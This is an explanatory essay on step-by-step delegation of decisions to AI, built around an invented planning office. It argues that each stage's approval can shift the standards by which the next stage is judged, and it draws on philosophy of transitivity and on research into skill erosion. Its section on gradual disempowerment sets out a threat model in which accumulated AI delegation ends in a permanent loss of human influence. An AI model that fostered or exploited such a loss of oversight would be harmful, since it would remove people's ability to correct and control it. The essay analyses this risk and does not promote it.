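# Shifting evaluative standards during step-by-step delegation to AI

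## Delegation in small steps, and who judges each step

Delegation to AI means handing work or decisions from people to AI systems. Organisations often do this in stages. For example, they may start with a drafting tool, later let the AI handle easy cases automatically, and then give it wider authority. At each stage, somebody judges whether the next one would be an improvement. But the earlier stages can change what that person wants, what they can still do for themselves, and what they regard as normal service. It is then unclear how much weight a series of approvals deserves, since the people giving them may have changed along the way.

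A city planning office might delegate decisions on building permits to an AI system in three steps. In condition D0, before any delegation, officers decide every permit. An officer reads the drawings, perhaps visits the street, weighs the neighbours' letters and signs a decision. In D1, the AI system drafts a report and an officer decides. In D2, the system decides routine cases by itself, and officers review a sample. In D3, it decides every case, and officers hear appeals.

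The staff of D0 look at D1 and like it. They spend much of their week checking that applicants have attached the right plans. The system would take over that chore, and the staff would still make every decision.

Two years later, the office considers D2. Its officers now sign most drafts unchanged, and the newer ones have never written a report from scratch. Applicants complain if an answer takes more than a fortnight, and requiring a human signature on a simple loft conversion has begun to seem like a pointless delay. The officers approve D2, which seems to them a small change. Some years later, reviewers find few errors in the sampled cases, though they rarely handle a whole case themselves and may miss some. Most complaints now concern the hard cases, which people still decide, slowly and not always consistently. Giving those cases to the system too, with an appeal for anyone unhappy with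 the result, seems like a minor final step.

The staff at D0 would have refused D3. They believed that a named person has to decide a contested permit and answer for the decision, and that an appeal catches only the mistakes that somebody notices and has the energy to fight. If they would have refused even knowing exactly how accurate the software would become, then better information about the software does not explain the later approvals.

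The thesis is that people who delegate to AI in small steps can approve every step and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start, because living with each step changes the standard by which they judge the next. Their approvals together therefore do not show that the last situation is better than the first by the standard of anyone who gave them.

This does not settle whether D3 is worse. The staff of D0 may have overestimated their own importance, and their successors may have learned something since.

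The argument appears to have no single founding text. It draws on philosophical work on how people adapt their preferences to what is available, L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change the person who chooses them, and Krister Bykvist's work on well-being when a person's preferences depend on the life they lead. It also draws on the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's work on adaptive preferences and on recent studies of people who use AI. Writers on AI risk raise the concern that connects this work.

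### Where real offices stand

PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, is already a clear case of D1. Larter and Thacker's *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026) reports that it reduces the time officers spend assessing householder applications by up to 58%. According to a Spanish news report, OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, the system checks that the documents are complete, compares the application with heritage restrictions and planning rules, looks for neighbours' objections, and writes a report with citations that the officer can edit before deciding. After trials in three councils, the government is extending it to 15. An earlier article, Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, reported an assurance that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision.

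OKDIARIO reports that, according to the company, officers approved more than 70% of the system's reports without changes. The drafts may be good, or officers may have stopped checking them carefully. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control once the job becomes quickly endorsing whatever the machine proposes. The figure alone does not show which explanation is right. Either way, an officer in D1 who sees it could use it to argue for D2, on the grounds that there is no point in signing reports that nobody changes.

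Dubai plans to go further. In August 2026 its municipality announced a system to issue permits for all private and investment villas automatically, with manual review only in exceptional cases (Saseendran, *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days to minutes*). For villas, the plan lies somewhere between D2 and D3. Several American cities are closer to D1 or have not reached it. They use AI to catch incomplete applications, and some officials say they aim to leave final decisions to human reviewers (Sequeira, *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*).

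These are different cities at different points, which is much weaker evidence than one office followed over time would be. They do show that administrations choose conditions like D1 and D2 in practice, and that ideas of a normal wait vary widely. An average householder case in England takes eight weeks and the government wants four, while Dubai promises minutes.

### Preferences, standards and betterness

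An officer prefers D1 to D0 if, taking everything into account, that officer ranks D1 above D0. Preferring is different from choosing. An officer who votes for D1 because the budget leaves no alternative can still prefer D0.

An evaluator's standard is whatever they use to rank conditions, including their preferences, their ability to detect quality, and the level they take as normal. Two officers may both want sound and fair decisions and still rank D2 differently because only one of them can recognise a bad decision when reading it.

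Betterness is the relation "is better than". Without qualification, "D2 is better than D1" is a claim about the two conditions that doesn't depend on who is judging. Evaluator-relative betterness is the more modest claim that D2 is better than D1 by the standard of a named person or group. In the planning story, the evaluator E0 is the office before any delegation, E1 is the office after the first step, E2 is the office after the second, and so on. E2 may be the same people as E0, now used to the new arrangements, or mostly new people because of staff turnover.

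A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between C and B and between B and A, it also holds between C and A. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not. Most people assume that "better than" is transitive, and the planning story can look like a counterexample until one writes down who is judging each step.

| Comparison | Evaluator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
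| D1 with D0 | E0 | D1 is better |
| D2 with D1 | E1 | D2 is better |
| D3 with D2 | E2 | D3 is better |
| D3 with D0 | E0 | D0 is better |

The first three rows show stepwise approval, in which those living in each condition judge the next one better. The last row shows a judgement about the path that compares its end with its beginning.

Offices are set up to judge individual steps. When someone proposes D2, somebody compares it with D1 and a committee votes. No one ever proposes replacing D0 with D3, so the question about the whole path may never come up. If someone does raise it, the answer may depend on who judges, since it is no under E0 but may well be yes under E2.

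A path can also have drawbacks that are hard to see in any one step. An office in D1 can return to D0 by switching off the drafting tool, but an office that has spent ten years in D3 employs nobody who has recently decided an ordinary case from start to finish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names accumulated delegation as one possible route to a permanent loss of human influence. It requires that realistic means of restoring that influence be gone, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. By that test, D3 is not yet disempowerment, but it becomes a candidate once the office can no longer find or train people to take the work back.

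A path can end badly for reasons other than shifting standards. The officers might have misjudged the facts at some step, or a budget cut might have forced the change despite their objections throughout. The thesis concerns cases in which the officers sincerely approved.

### Why the question arises for AI

Many tools change the people who use them. A washing machine, for example, probably changes what its owner counts as clean. With AI, people can also delegate the judging itself. Officers who stop reading drawings stop practising the skill they would need to check the system.

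AI systems can also pass on values. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that language models encode preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, and that these preferences come from training and corporate design decisions. Users who treat the output as neutral information may adopt the preferences without noticing. The paper also says that AI advice can improve poor decisions and widen access to expertise, and it raises a difficult question for any verdict on delegation: better or worse "relative to what baseline"?

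Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the general problem that an AI system's actions may influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. Großmann's example is a gradual drift in social norms towards accepting AI agency. Großmann argues only that this could happen, and evidence from AI users is needed to show whether it does. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines the kind of change to look for as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, including in what people delegate and how they verify it.

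### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of losing control by small steps. Its scenario requires neither a sudden leap in AI capabilities nor an AI system plotting to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve human wants fairly well. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI supplies that labour and thought instead, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first weakens too. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and politics shapes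 the economy. By the end of the process, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

In the economy, the mechanism is income. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers, who spend it, so firms have reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers. The state also depends on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who could refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion (the planning officers of D0 are a small example). Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens with states that live on oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens.

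The early part of this process could look good. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows strongly, crime and low-level corruption fall, and public services become more efficient, while citizens lose the ability to influence how they are governed. People living through it would have real improvements to approve at each step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a possible earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output departs from human values.

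The account addresses shifting standards in its discussion of culture. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them, which limited how harmful they could become, because a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it. AI can create, select and spread cultural material itself, which weakens this limit. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues add the complication that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". They note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. But they argue that one can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

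That answer is reasonable but incomplete. The paper defines a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. If the process changes what humans want, a system could score well at the end because people have come to want what it provides. It may be doing fine by the wants of E3 even though it has drifted badly by those of E0, and the definition leaves open whose wants to use. Switching to welfare helps only if one can define welfare without relying on those same wants, and philosophers disagree about that.

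In the paper's account, competition is the main driver of delegation to AI. Those who resist it lose out to those who do not, whatever either group thinks of the result.

The main objection is that people could avoid this outcome if engineers made each AI system do what its designers intend. People with power could then ask their systems where a proposed arrangement leads, get an honest answer, and refuse to give up their influence. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, considered a version of this objection in which an AI truly aligned with someone would help that person avoid "multipolar traps", situations in which each competitor does what competition demands and all of them end up worse off. Duvenaud called the objection a good one and granted that alignment with designers' intentions might be sufficient, but he replied that races to the bottom will remain hard to avoid because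 competition operates on so many levels. If coordination is difficult, people may enter such a trap even when they see it coming.

Shifting standards suggest a different reply for people who see no trap. If E2 asks whether the office should move to D3, an adviser that faithfully serves what E2 wants can truthfully answer yes. It could add that E0 would have been appalled, if somebody thought to ask and a record of E0's views survived, but E2 might dismiss those views as outdated.

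Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would check it. In these scenarios, society therefore slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. There is dissent in permitting too. Sequeira reports that when Denver's council approved a contract of around $4.6 million for AI plan review, one member voted against it, citing the inaccuracies of AI systems.

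The loom-breakers' resistance counts against the idea that a whole population adapts smoothly, but it counts less against the planning office example. The loom-breakers were losing their livelihoods, and they judged that loss by a standard the looms had not had time to change. If standards shift as the thesis says, opposition should come early, or when a step is large, and fade once people have lived with the change. If opposition instead grows with every step, the thesis is wrong about those people.

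## Why approving every step does not make betterness intransitive

The planning office approved every step towards D3, but E0 preferred D0 to D3, so the four verdicts seem to run in a circle. If they were all claims about one relation, that relation could not be transitive, because the three approvals would imply that D3 is better than D0. But the approvals came from evaluators with different standards. The argument has three premises:

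1. Each evaluator judges the next condition better than the present one. E0 ranks D1 above D0, E1 ranks D2 above D1, and E2 ranks D3 above D2.
2. The evaluators' standards differ, so E1 and E2 need not rank the conditions as E0 does.
3. Among judgments of what is better by somebody's standard, transitivity links only those made by the same standard.

The approvals therefore do not show that D3 is better than D0 by E0's, E1's or E2's standard. Even combined with E0's refusal of D3, they give no reason to doubt that betterness is transitive. Inferring what is better without qualification from these relative judgments would require a further premise.

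The notation "y >₀ x" means that E0 ranks y above x, and >₁ and >₂ are used in the same way for E1 and E2. E0's ranking is transitive if z >₀ y and y >₀ x together imply z >₀ x. The approvals are D1 >₀ D0, D2 >₁ D1 and D3 >₂ D2. Transitivity cannot combine any of these approvals, because it applies only to judgments with the same subscript and each approval has a different one.

### Four consistent rankings

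Here are some invented scores for the planning office. Higher is better.

| Evaluator | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| E1 | 45 | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| E2 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| E3 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 75 |

The layout follows a grid that Bykvist uses in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) for people whose preferences depend on the life they lead. Each row holds one evaluator's attitudes to all the conditions, including those the evaluator is not living in. The ranking in each row is transitive because "is a larger number than" is transitive.

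The people who decide on each step approve it. E0 prefers D1 to D0 by 60 to 50, E1 prefers D2 to D1 by 65 to 60, and E2 prefers D3 to D2 by 70 to 65. Yet E0 would have stopped at D1 and ranks D3 last. E1 also ranks D3 last, slightly below D0, even though E1 approved D2. The office sees the whole path as an improvement only after living with D2.

The evaluators' gains of 10, 5 and 5 points do not add up to an overall improvement of 20, because they come from different rows and the table gives no basis for equating one of E1's points with one of E2's. No evaluator would agree with that total. Between D0 and D3, E0 sees a loss of 30 points and E1 a loss of 5, while E2 sees a gain of 35 and E3 a gain of 55. For the same reason, E3's score of 75 for D3 does not show that E3 is happier than E0 was in D0 with a score of 50. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares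 the economic version of this problem to a measuring rod that changes its length with the table it measures.

In this table, the later evaluators are glad of where they ended up, but stepwise approval doesn't guarantee that. If E2's score for D0 were 75 instead of 35, E2 would still prefer D3 to D2 and approve the last step. But E0, E1 and E2, who between them approved every step, would all prefer the original office (D0) to the final one (D3). This could happen if the office had lost the staff it would need to go back, so that E2 could choose only between D2 and D3.

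### A circle of approvals

A case with three conditions shows why approval cannot, in general, prove that there was an improvement and that E0 was just slow to recognise it.

Suppose a council can have its permits decided by its own officers (A), by software (B) or by outside consultants (C). People used to the officers are tired of waiting, so they rank the software first, and they rank the consultants last because of the cost. People used to the software miss being able to discuss their plans with someone, so they rank the consultants first and the slow officers last. People used to the consultants resent the fees, so they rank the officers first, and they rank the software last because it doesn't explain its decisions.

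| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to A | B | A | C |
| Used to B | C | B | A |
| Used to C | A | C | B |

The council moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and at each move the people living in the present condition approve. Every judge has a consistent ranking. But if approval of a move proved that the new condition was better without qualification, then B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. If betterness is transitive, A would then be better than itself. So anyone who believes that betterness is transitive must deny that approval of a move always proves the new condition is better without qualification.

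Bykvist and von Weizsäcker each give exactly this pattern of preferences under different labels, though neither is writing about AI. Von Weizsäcker writes about bundles of goods and the preferences people form by consuming them. He calls a series of bundles an "improving sequence" if people prefer each bundle to the one before, judging by the preferences they formed when consuming the earlier one. This is stepwise approval, and in his example the sequence returns to its starting point.

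Nobody in the example regrets a move after making it, so the example shows more than fickleness. People used to the software still rank it above the officers they left behind, and the same holds after the other two moves. An office therefore cannot confirm that a step was an improvement by asking its staff a year later whether they would go back. In the example they would say no after every move, even though the third move returns them to where they began.

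Bykvist derives the circle from a principle called Dominance, which says that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they were living, the preferred life is better for them. This seems hard to deny, and it requires more than stepwise approval, since the person must prefer the new life both before and after the move. Yet applying Dominance to each pair of lives makes B better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. Bykvist notes that philosophers dispute whether circular betterness is impossible, but he counts the circle against any theory of well-being that accepts Dominance. Von Weizsäcker instead looks for further conditions on preferences that rule out such circles.

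The circle also weakens the money pump, a familiar test for intransitive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. Alex starts with C and 100 dollars, and after three trades has C and 97 dollars. But a firm could also charge the council for each reorganisation, provided that the fee was too small to change anyone's vote. The council would then lose money on every lap, even though none of its judges had intransitive preferences.

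### When one judge is enough

Some philosophers think that a chain of approvals can produce a bad result even if the judge's standards never change. If delegation works like that, the planning office could go from D0 to D3 without anyone's standards changing, and shifting standards would not be needed to explain the move.

Spectrum arguments are one source of this idea. Stuart Rachels developed the first one against transitivity in 1993. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) presents a version in which he asks an audience two questions. The first is whether it would be better to have a pain of some intensity or a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone picks the shorter, more intense pain. The second is whether a very long life would be better with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or with sixteen bites a month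 and no torture. Almost everyone picks the extra bite, however long the life lasts. Temkin has asked thousands of people and estimates that well over 95% give these answers.

A series of small changes connects the torture to the extra bite. Each change makes the pain slightly milder but several times as long. According to the answers about slightly milder pain, each change makes things worse. Transitivity then implies that the life with the torture is better than the life with the extra bite, which almost nobody believes.

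The same people give both sets of answers in one sitting, so a change of judge cannot explain the difference. Temkin suggests that the considerations relevant to a comparison may depend on which two things one is comparing. People roughly multiply intensity by duration when they compare two similar pains, but not when they compare torture with a mosquito bite. In the planning office, the answers differ because the judge changes. E0 refuses the step from D1 to D2 when asked about it directly, whereas Temkin's listeners give the same answer for every neighbouring pair.

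Temkin used to conclude that betterness is not transitive, but he now thinks that claim is too strong. He holds that transitivity, the judgments about similar pains and the judgment about torture cannot all be true, and that any of them would be hard to give up.

Other philosophers defend transitivity. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, shows that a similar problem arises without assuming it. Suppose that whenever some period of pain is worse than two years of torture, a long enough period of slightly milder pain is too. Three years of torture are worse than two, so applying the principle repeatedly implies that some number of years with a mild hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Every comparison is with the same two years of torture, so the argument doesn't rely on transitivity. Pummer concludes that the original argument gives at most weak reason to reject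 transitivity, since people who accept its other premises already face a similar problem without it. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, uses mixtures of good and bad experiences to argue that opponents of transitivity would have to rank something good below something that isn't good.

The shifting-standards explanation doesn't depend on whether "better than" is transitive. John Broome holds that it is transitive by definition, and someone who agrees with him can still accept every row of the planning office's scores.

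The self-torturer is closer to gradual delegation, because it involves a series of decisions over time. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a person attached to a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1000. Each step up is too small to feel and earns the person $10,000, but they can never permanently go back down. At every setting, taking one more step seems better than stopping. At setting 1000 they have $10 million and would give it all back to return to 0.

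In the standard telling, the self-torturer may try out all the settings once a week before deciding whether to move up. They therefore know what the highest setting feels like before they begin, and at setting 600 they can remind themselves what 0 was like. An officer in D2 cannot try out D0 in this way. The self-torturer's preferences also stay the same throughout, since they always prefer the next setting to the present one and 0 to 1000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the case as one of stable but intransitive preferences, separately from cases in which preferences change over time.

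Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the problem lies in vague goals. Avoiding extreme pain requires stopping somewhere, but no particular step makes the difference between success and failure. Similarly, skipping any one hour of work on a book does no harm, but skipping every hour means the book never gets written.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, deny that a careful person would have these preferences. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1000 causes no discomfort either, which contradicts the story. At least one step must make some difference, if only to the chance of feeling worse at a given moment. A revised version of the puzzle allows for tiny differences and assumes that $10,000 outweighs each of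 them. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that this reasoning relies on a shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect, people often ignore it and decide by the respect in which the options clearly differ.

Voorhoeve and Binmore show how the shortcut produces circular preferences, using job applicants scored on intelligence and experience. Suppose x scores 2 on intelligence and 6 on experience, y scores 3 and 4, and z scores 4 and 2, and an employer ignores differences of one point. The employer prefers x to y and y to z, because each pair differs by only one point in intelligence and the employer then chooses the more experienced applicant. Between x and z, both differences are too large to ignore, and if the employer then goes by intelligence, the employer prefers z to x. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational employer who noticed this pattern would revise at least one of the choices.

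An office might divide its permits into a hundred classes and hand them to the AI system one at a time, beginning with porches and garages. At each decision, the committee judges that human oversight will stay about the same while the waiting time clearly falls. The goal of keeping people in charge of planning is also vague, and no single class of permit decides whether the office achieves it. The committee could approve all hundred transfers without ever changing its standard and still be appalled by the result.

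### Asking one evaluator about every pair

Telling these explanations apart requires holding the evaluator fixed. Before any delegation, E0 would compare all six pairs of the conditions D0, D1, D2 and D3.

| E0's view of the separate steps | E0's view of D3 and D0 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a step that the office later approved | D0 is better | The later approval reflects a different standard |
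| Accepts every step | D0 is better | E0's preferences are intransitive |
| Accepts every step | D3 is better | E0 would have agreed to the whole path |

With the invented scores, E0 is in the top row of this table, because E0 prefers D1 to D2 by 60 to 45.

In this test, E0 has to compare pairs, since a ranked list or a set of scores is transitive by construction and would hide any circle. The pairs should include the steps that the office will vote on, because E0 might refuse to go from D1 to D2 in one move but accept each of a hundred small transfers between them. E0 also needs the facts that later evaluators will have about the software's accuracy. Somebody has to record E0's answers at the time, because if E2 reconstructs them later, the result is partly E2's judgment. Even a good record is limited, because E0 can only judge D2 and D3 from a description.

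Researchers who run choice experiments face the same problem. Someone who chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday may have intransitive preferences, or may have a consistent ranking that changed during the week. One way to check is the mixture model, which *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* defines for people, animals and language models. An individual fits the model if their choices could come from drawing a ranking at random for each choice from a set of transitive rankings.

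The model makes a testable prediction. Let P(X,Y) be the probability of choosing X over Y. Then for any three options:

P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) − P(X,Z) ≤ 1

The probability of drawing a ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z is at least P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) − 1, and every such ranking also puts X above Z.

The council's circle fits the model exactly. If each of its three rankings applies a third of the time, the council chooses C over B with probability two thirds, B over A with probability two thirds, and C over A with probability one third. The left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. A single judge who always chose C over B, B over A and A over C would give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which exceeds it.

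This distinction has changed how researchers read real data. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the original study had classed people as intransitive using an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using models in which behaviour can vary while preferences remain transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reached the conclusion in its title by applying the mixture model to patients' repeated choices among five items. By contrast, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* found three smells that worms preferred in a circle, and ruled out the pooling of worms with different rankings as the cause.

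These experiments show that changing rankings can look like intransitive preferences and that researchers can sometimes tell the two apart. They are not evidence that delegation changes anyone's ranking. The mixture model assumes that rankings vary randomly, whereas the thesis about delegation is that living in each condition shifts the evaluator's ranking in a particular direction.

An office may also have several of these problems at once. When it hands over the first few classes of permit, experienced officers may ignore a small loss of oversight each time. By the fiftieth class, the same officers may no longer regard reduced oversight as a loss.

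A remedy for one of these problems may not work for another, so it matters which one an office has. The philosopher Michael Bratman advises the self-torturer to plan to stop at a tolerable setting and keep to that plan, on the grounds that someone who keeps adjusting it will regret the outcome. This works for a committee that still dislikes D3 when it gets there, but it gives E2 no reason to stop, since E3 scores D3 at 75 and won't regret the outcome.

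### Better without qualification

Bykvist considers making betterness relative to a set of preferences, but calls this "a last resort". If people are told only that a life is better relative to some attitudes and worse relative to others, they still don't know what they want to know, which is whether it is better "period".

This is a fair objection to a theory of well-being. If the planning office wants to know whether to reverse D3, a list of four evaluators' verdicts doesn't settle the matter. The office would need a way to choose among the standards or combine them, or an account of welfare that doesn't rest on preferences. Bykvist proposes scoring each life by the attitudes held while living it. But the argument about stepwise approval uses relative betterness only to describe what the evaluators have judged. Its conclusion is negative, and a better theory of well-being wouldn't overturn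 it. Someone who thinks D3 is better without qualification still needs a reason beyond each group's approval of the next step.

A harder objection starts from the idea that betterness is a fact about the conditions themselves. Temkin describes a view of this kind, on which how good an outcome is depends only on its internal features. One can then picture each outcome as having a number that doesn't depend on who evaluates it, and transitivity follows. On this view, E0, E1 and E2 are more like witnesses. If all three are right that the next condition is better, then D3 is better than D0, even though they are different people with different standards.

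This is correct, and it makes the approvals evidence that D3 is better than D0, which would follow if they were all true. But E0's judgment that D0 is better than D3 is evidence too. If betterness is a transitive fact, the four verdicts cannot all be true, so at least one evaluator is mistaken, and we can't tell which one by counting votes. E0 judged D3 from a description and may have misjudged it, so D3 may still be a real improvement. But E2 may have approved D3 after losing the ability to recognise a bad decision.

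On this view, each evaluator's reliability matters, and it may change along the path. Suppose that E0's approval has a 90% chance of being correct, E1's 80% and E2's 60%, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all three are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. This is not the probability that D3 is better than D0, because D3 could still be better even if one approval was mistaken.

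Assuming that evaluators' errors are independent is also generous. If relying on the system both weakens officers' skills and makes further reliance seem normal, later evaluators will all tend to err towards approval. But experience could also improve their judgment. Officers in D2 have seen the software handle thousands of cases, while E0 had seen none, so they may be much better than E0 at judging its accuracy. The low error count in the sampled reviews is compatible with either effect being larger.

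## What changes in the evaluator: preferences, skills and expectations

Suppose the planning office's records show that E0 refused the step from D1 to D2 that E1 later approved. The officers may now want different things or expect faster service. They may have lost the ability to spot a bad decision or to make a good one themselves. Or the officers of D0 may have retired and left the vote to people who never worked in D0. In some of these cases E1's approval is poor evidence about the software, and in one of them E1 is right.

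### Preferences

The officers of D0 wanted decisions to be sound and to be made by a person. Even if the software and an officer would reach the same decision on a loft conversion, E0 prefers that the officer make it, while E2 no longer cares which of them does.

A change in preferences is a change in what people care about, or in how much weight they give it. An officer who opposed D2 only because the software seemed unreliable, and who dropped the objection after seeing its results, has not changed preferences. The officer always wanted accurate decisions and has learned that the software can provide them.

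Information can also change what people care about without giving them a reason to change. A few years of abusive letters from neighbours might end an officer's wish to decide contested cases, though the letters contain no argument for leaving those cases to software. So even if the officers learned something between two votes, what they learned must also bear on whether the next condition serves what they already wanted.

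Economists have often been wary of explaining behaviour by changes in taste, because such changes could explain almost anything. That caution is useful here, since officers can reverse a vote even when their preferences haven't changed.

### Expectations

An applicant who expects to wait eight weeks for an answer is pleased to get one after six, while an applicant used to waiting two weeks is angry. Both may want a quick answer equally badly, but they rate the same service differently because they expect different waits.

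*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who rate AI systems. They judged unchanged systems more harshly over time, while their ranking of the systems stayed stable. If a new norm lowers every score by the same amount, E1 will rank the four conditions as E0 did and vote the same way.

A shift in the norm can change a vote if people mind falling short of the norm more than they enjoy exceeding it. Suppose D2 is 4 points better than D1 on speed and 3 points worse on human attention, and officers weigh any shortfall from the norm twice as heavily as an equal gain above it.

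| What the officers take as normal | Score of D1 | Score of D2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1's speed and D1's attention | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | D1 |
| D2's speed and D1's attention | −8 | −6 | D2 |
| D2's speed and D2's attention | −8 + 3 = −5 | 0 | D2 |

The officers give speed and attention the same weight in every row. In the first row, they refuse D2. In the second, they have heard that a neighbouring council already works at D2's speed, so they now see their own wait as a failing and vote to move to D2. In the third, they are used to D2, and they favour keeping it by a wider margin than they favoured moving to it.

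In the second row, the norm for speed has to rise before the office's own service improves. This is plausible, because people also form expectations from what they see elsewhere. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* explains its own result this way, arguing that as AI systems in general improve, people hold each one to a higher standard, even those that have not changed.

### Losing the skill to check

Officers in D2 review a sample of the software's decisions. Suppose they review 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. Officers who had spent years deciding cases would catch 9 of the errors, but officers who rarely handle a whole case would catch 4. The recorded error rate would fall from 9% to 4% although the software had not improved. If the software got worse and made 15 errors, officers who catch 40% of them would record an error rate of only 6%.

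These officers want accurate decisions as much as E0 did and mean the same thing by "error", but they miss more errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's use of AI over three waves, reports signs of this loss of skill even in straightforward work.

### When the alternative decays

Officers who stop deciding cases also get worse at deciding them. As a result, the next step in delegation can be a real improvement by an unchanged standard. The following invented figures are the number of sound decisions per 100 routine cases, as measured by one fixed test of quality.

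| Arrangement | With practised officers | After some years in D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide alone (D0) | 90 | 70 |
| Software drafts, officers decide (D1) | 93 | 76 |
| Software decides (D2) | 80 | 80 |

At the start, D1 is the best arrangement and D2 the worst, so the office moves to D1 and would refuse D2. Some years later the software is just as good, but the officers are out of practice. They now miss faults in the drafts and sometimes make a good draft worse. D2 has become the best of the three arrangements, so the office moves to it. The office now makes 80 sound decisions, down from 90 at the start.

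This can happen without any change in preferences. Everyone wants sound decisions throughout and counts them the same way. E1 isn't making a mistake either, because 80 is more than 76. If E0 could see the second column, E0 would vote for D2 too. If anyone made a mistake, it was E0, who may have approved D1 because of the 93 without foreseeing the 76.

Decay of the alternative is therefore a rival to the thesis about shifting standards, although both explain the same series of votes. One difference is that officers in this example can consistently hold that the office was better off before and that it should still go ahead with D2. Their preferences also don't form a circle, because D0 with practised officers and D0 with officers out of practice are different conditions and need different names. Anyone who asks E0 in advance about the step from D1 to D2 has to specify how skilled the officers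 will be by then.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give a mathematical version of this process. Their model describes a learner who faces many similar tasks and hands a share p of them to an AI system. An outside grader marks all the work against a fixed target, so a drifting standard cannot be the cause of anything that happens. The learner's skill s and the AI's skill a both lie between 0 and 1, and the expected loss on a task is (1 − s)² for the learner and (1 − a)² for the AI. The share of delegated tasks changes at the rate

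κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

where κ is a positive number that sets how quickly the learner adjusts. The learner delegates more whenever the AI has the lower loss. If the AI's skill is 0.5, its loss is 0.25. A learner with skill 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 and delegates less as time goes on, while a learner with skill 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 and delegates more. Meanwhile, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation.

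The model has two stable end points, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Learners who start out almost alike can end at opposite extremes. Even a learner who is better than the AI can end up with no skill if they already delegate enough, because their skill drops below the AI's before they cut back. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI will, from some point on, do worse than they would have without it, whatever they gained at first. In their calculations, a more capable AI tends to make the apparent gain last longer.

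The long-run loss depends on the assumption that practice eventually makes an unaided learner perfect, while the AI stays below perfection. This may hold for contested planning cases. But if software decides routine cases better than the best officers ever did, losing the officers' skill doesn't make routine decisions worse. The office would still lose a way to check the software and a way to decide cases without it.

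Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population whose members tend to copy more successful colleagues. The benefit of working alone equals a person's current skill, between 0 and 1, while working with AI gives a fixed benefit b. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, so that AI-assisted work beats expert work. Without skill loss, the population would return to working alone as soon as b fell below 1. With skill loss, a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, so they benefit little from working alone and few colleagues copy them. For one set of learning speeds, the population returns to working alone only if b falls below about 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, populations of experts and of AI users both keep their current way of working.

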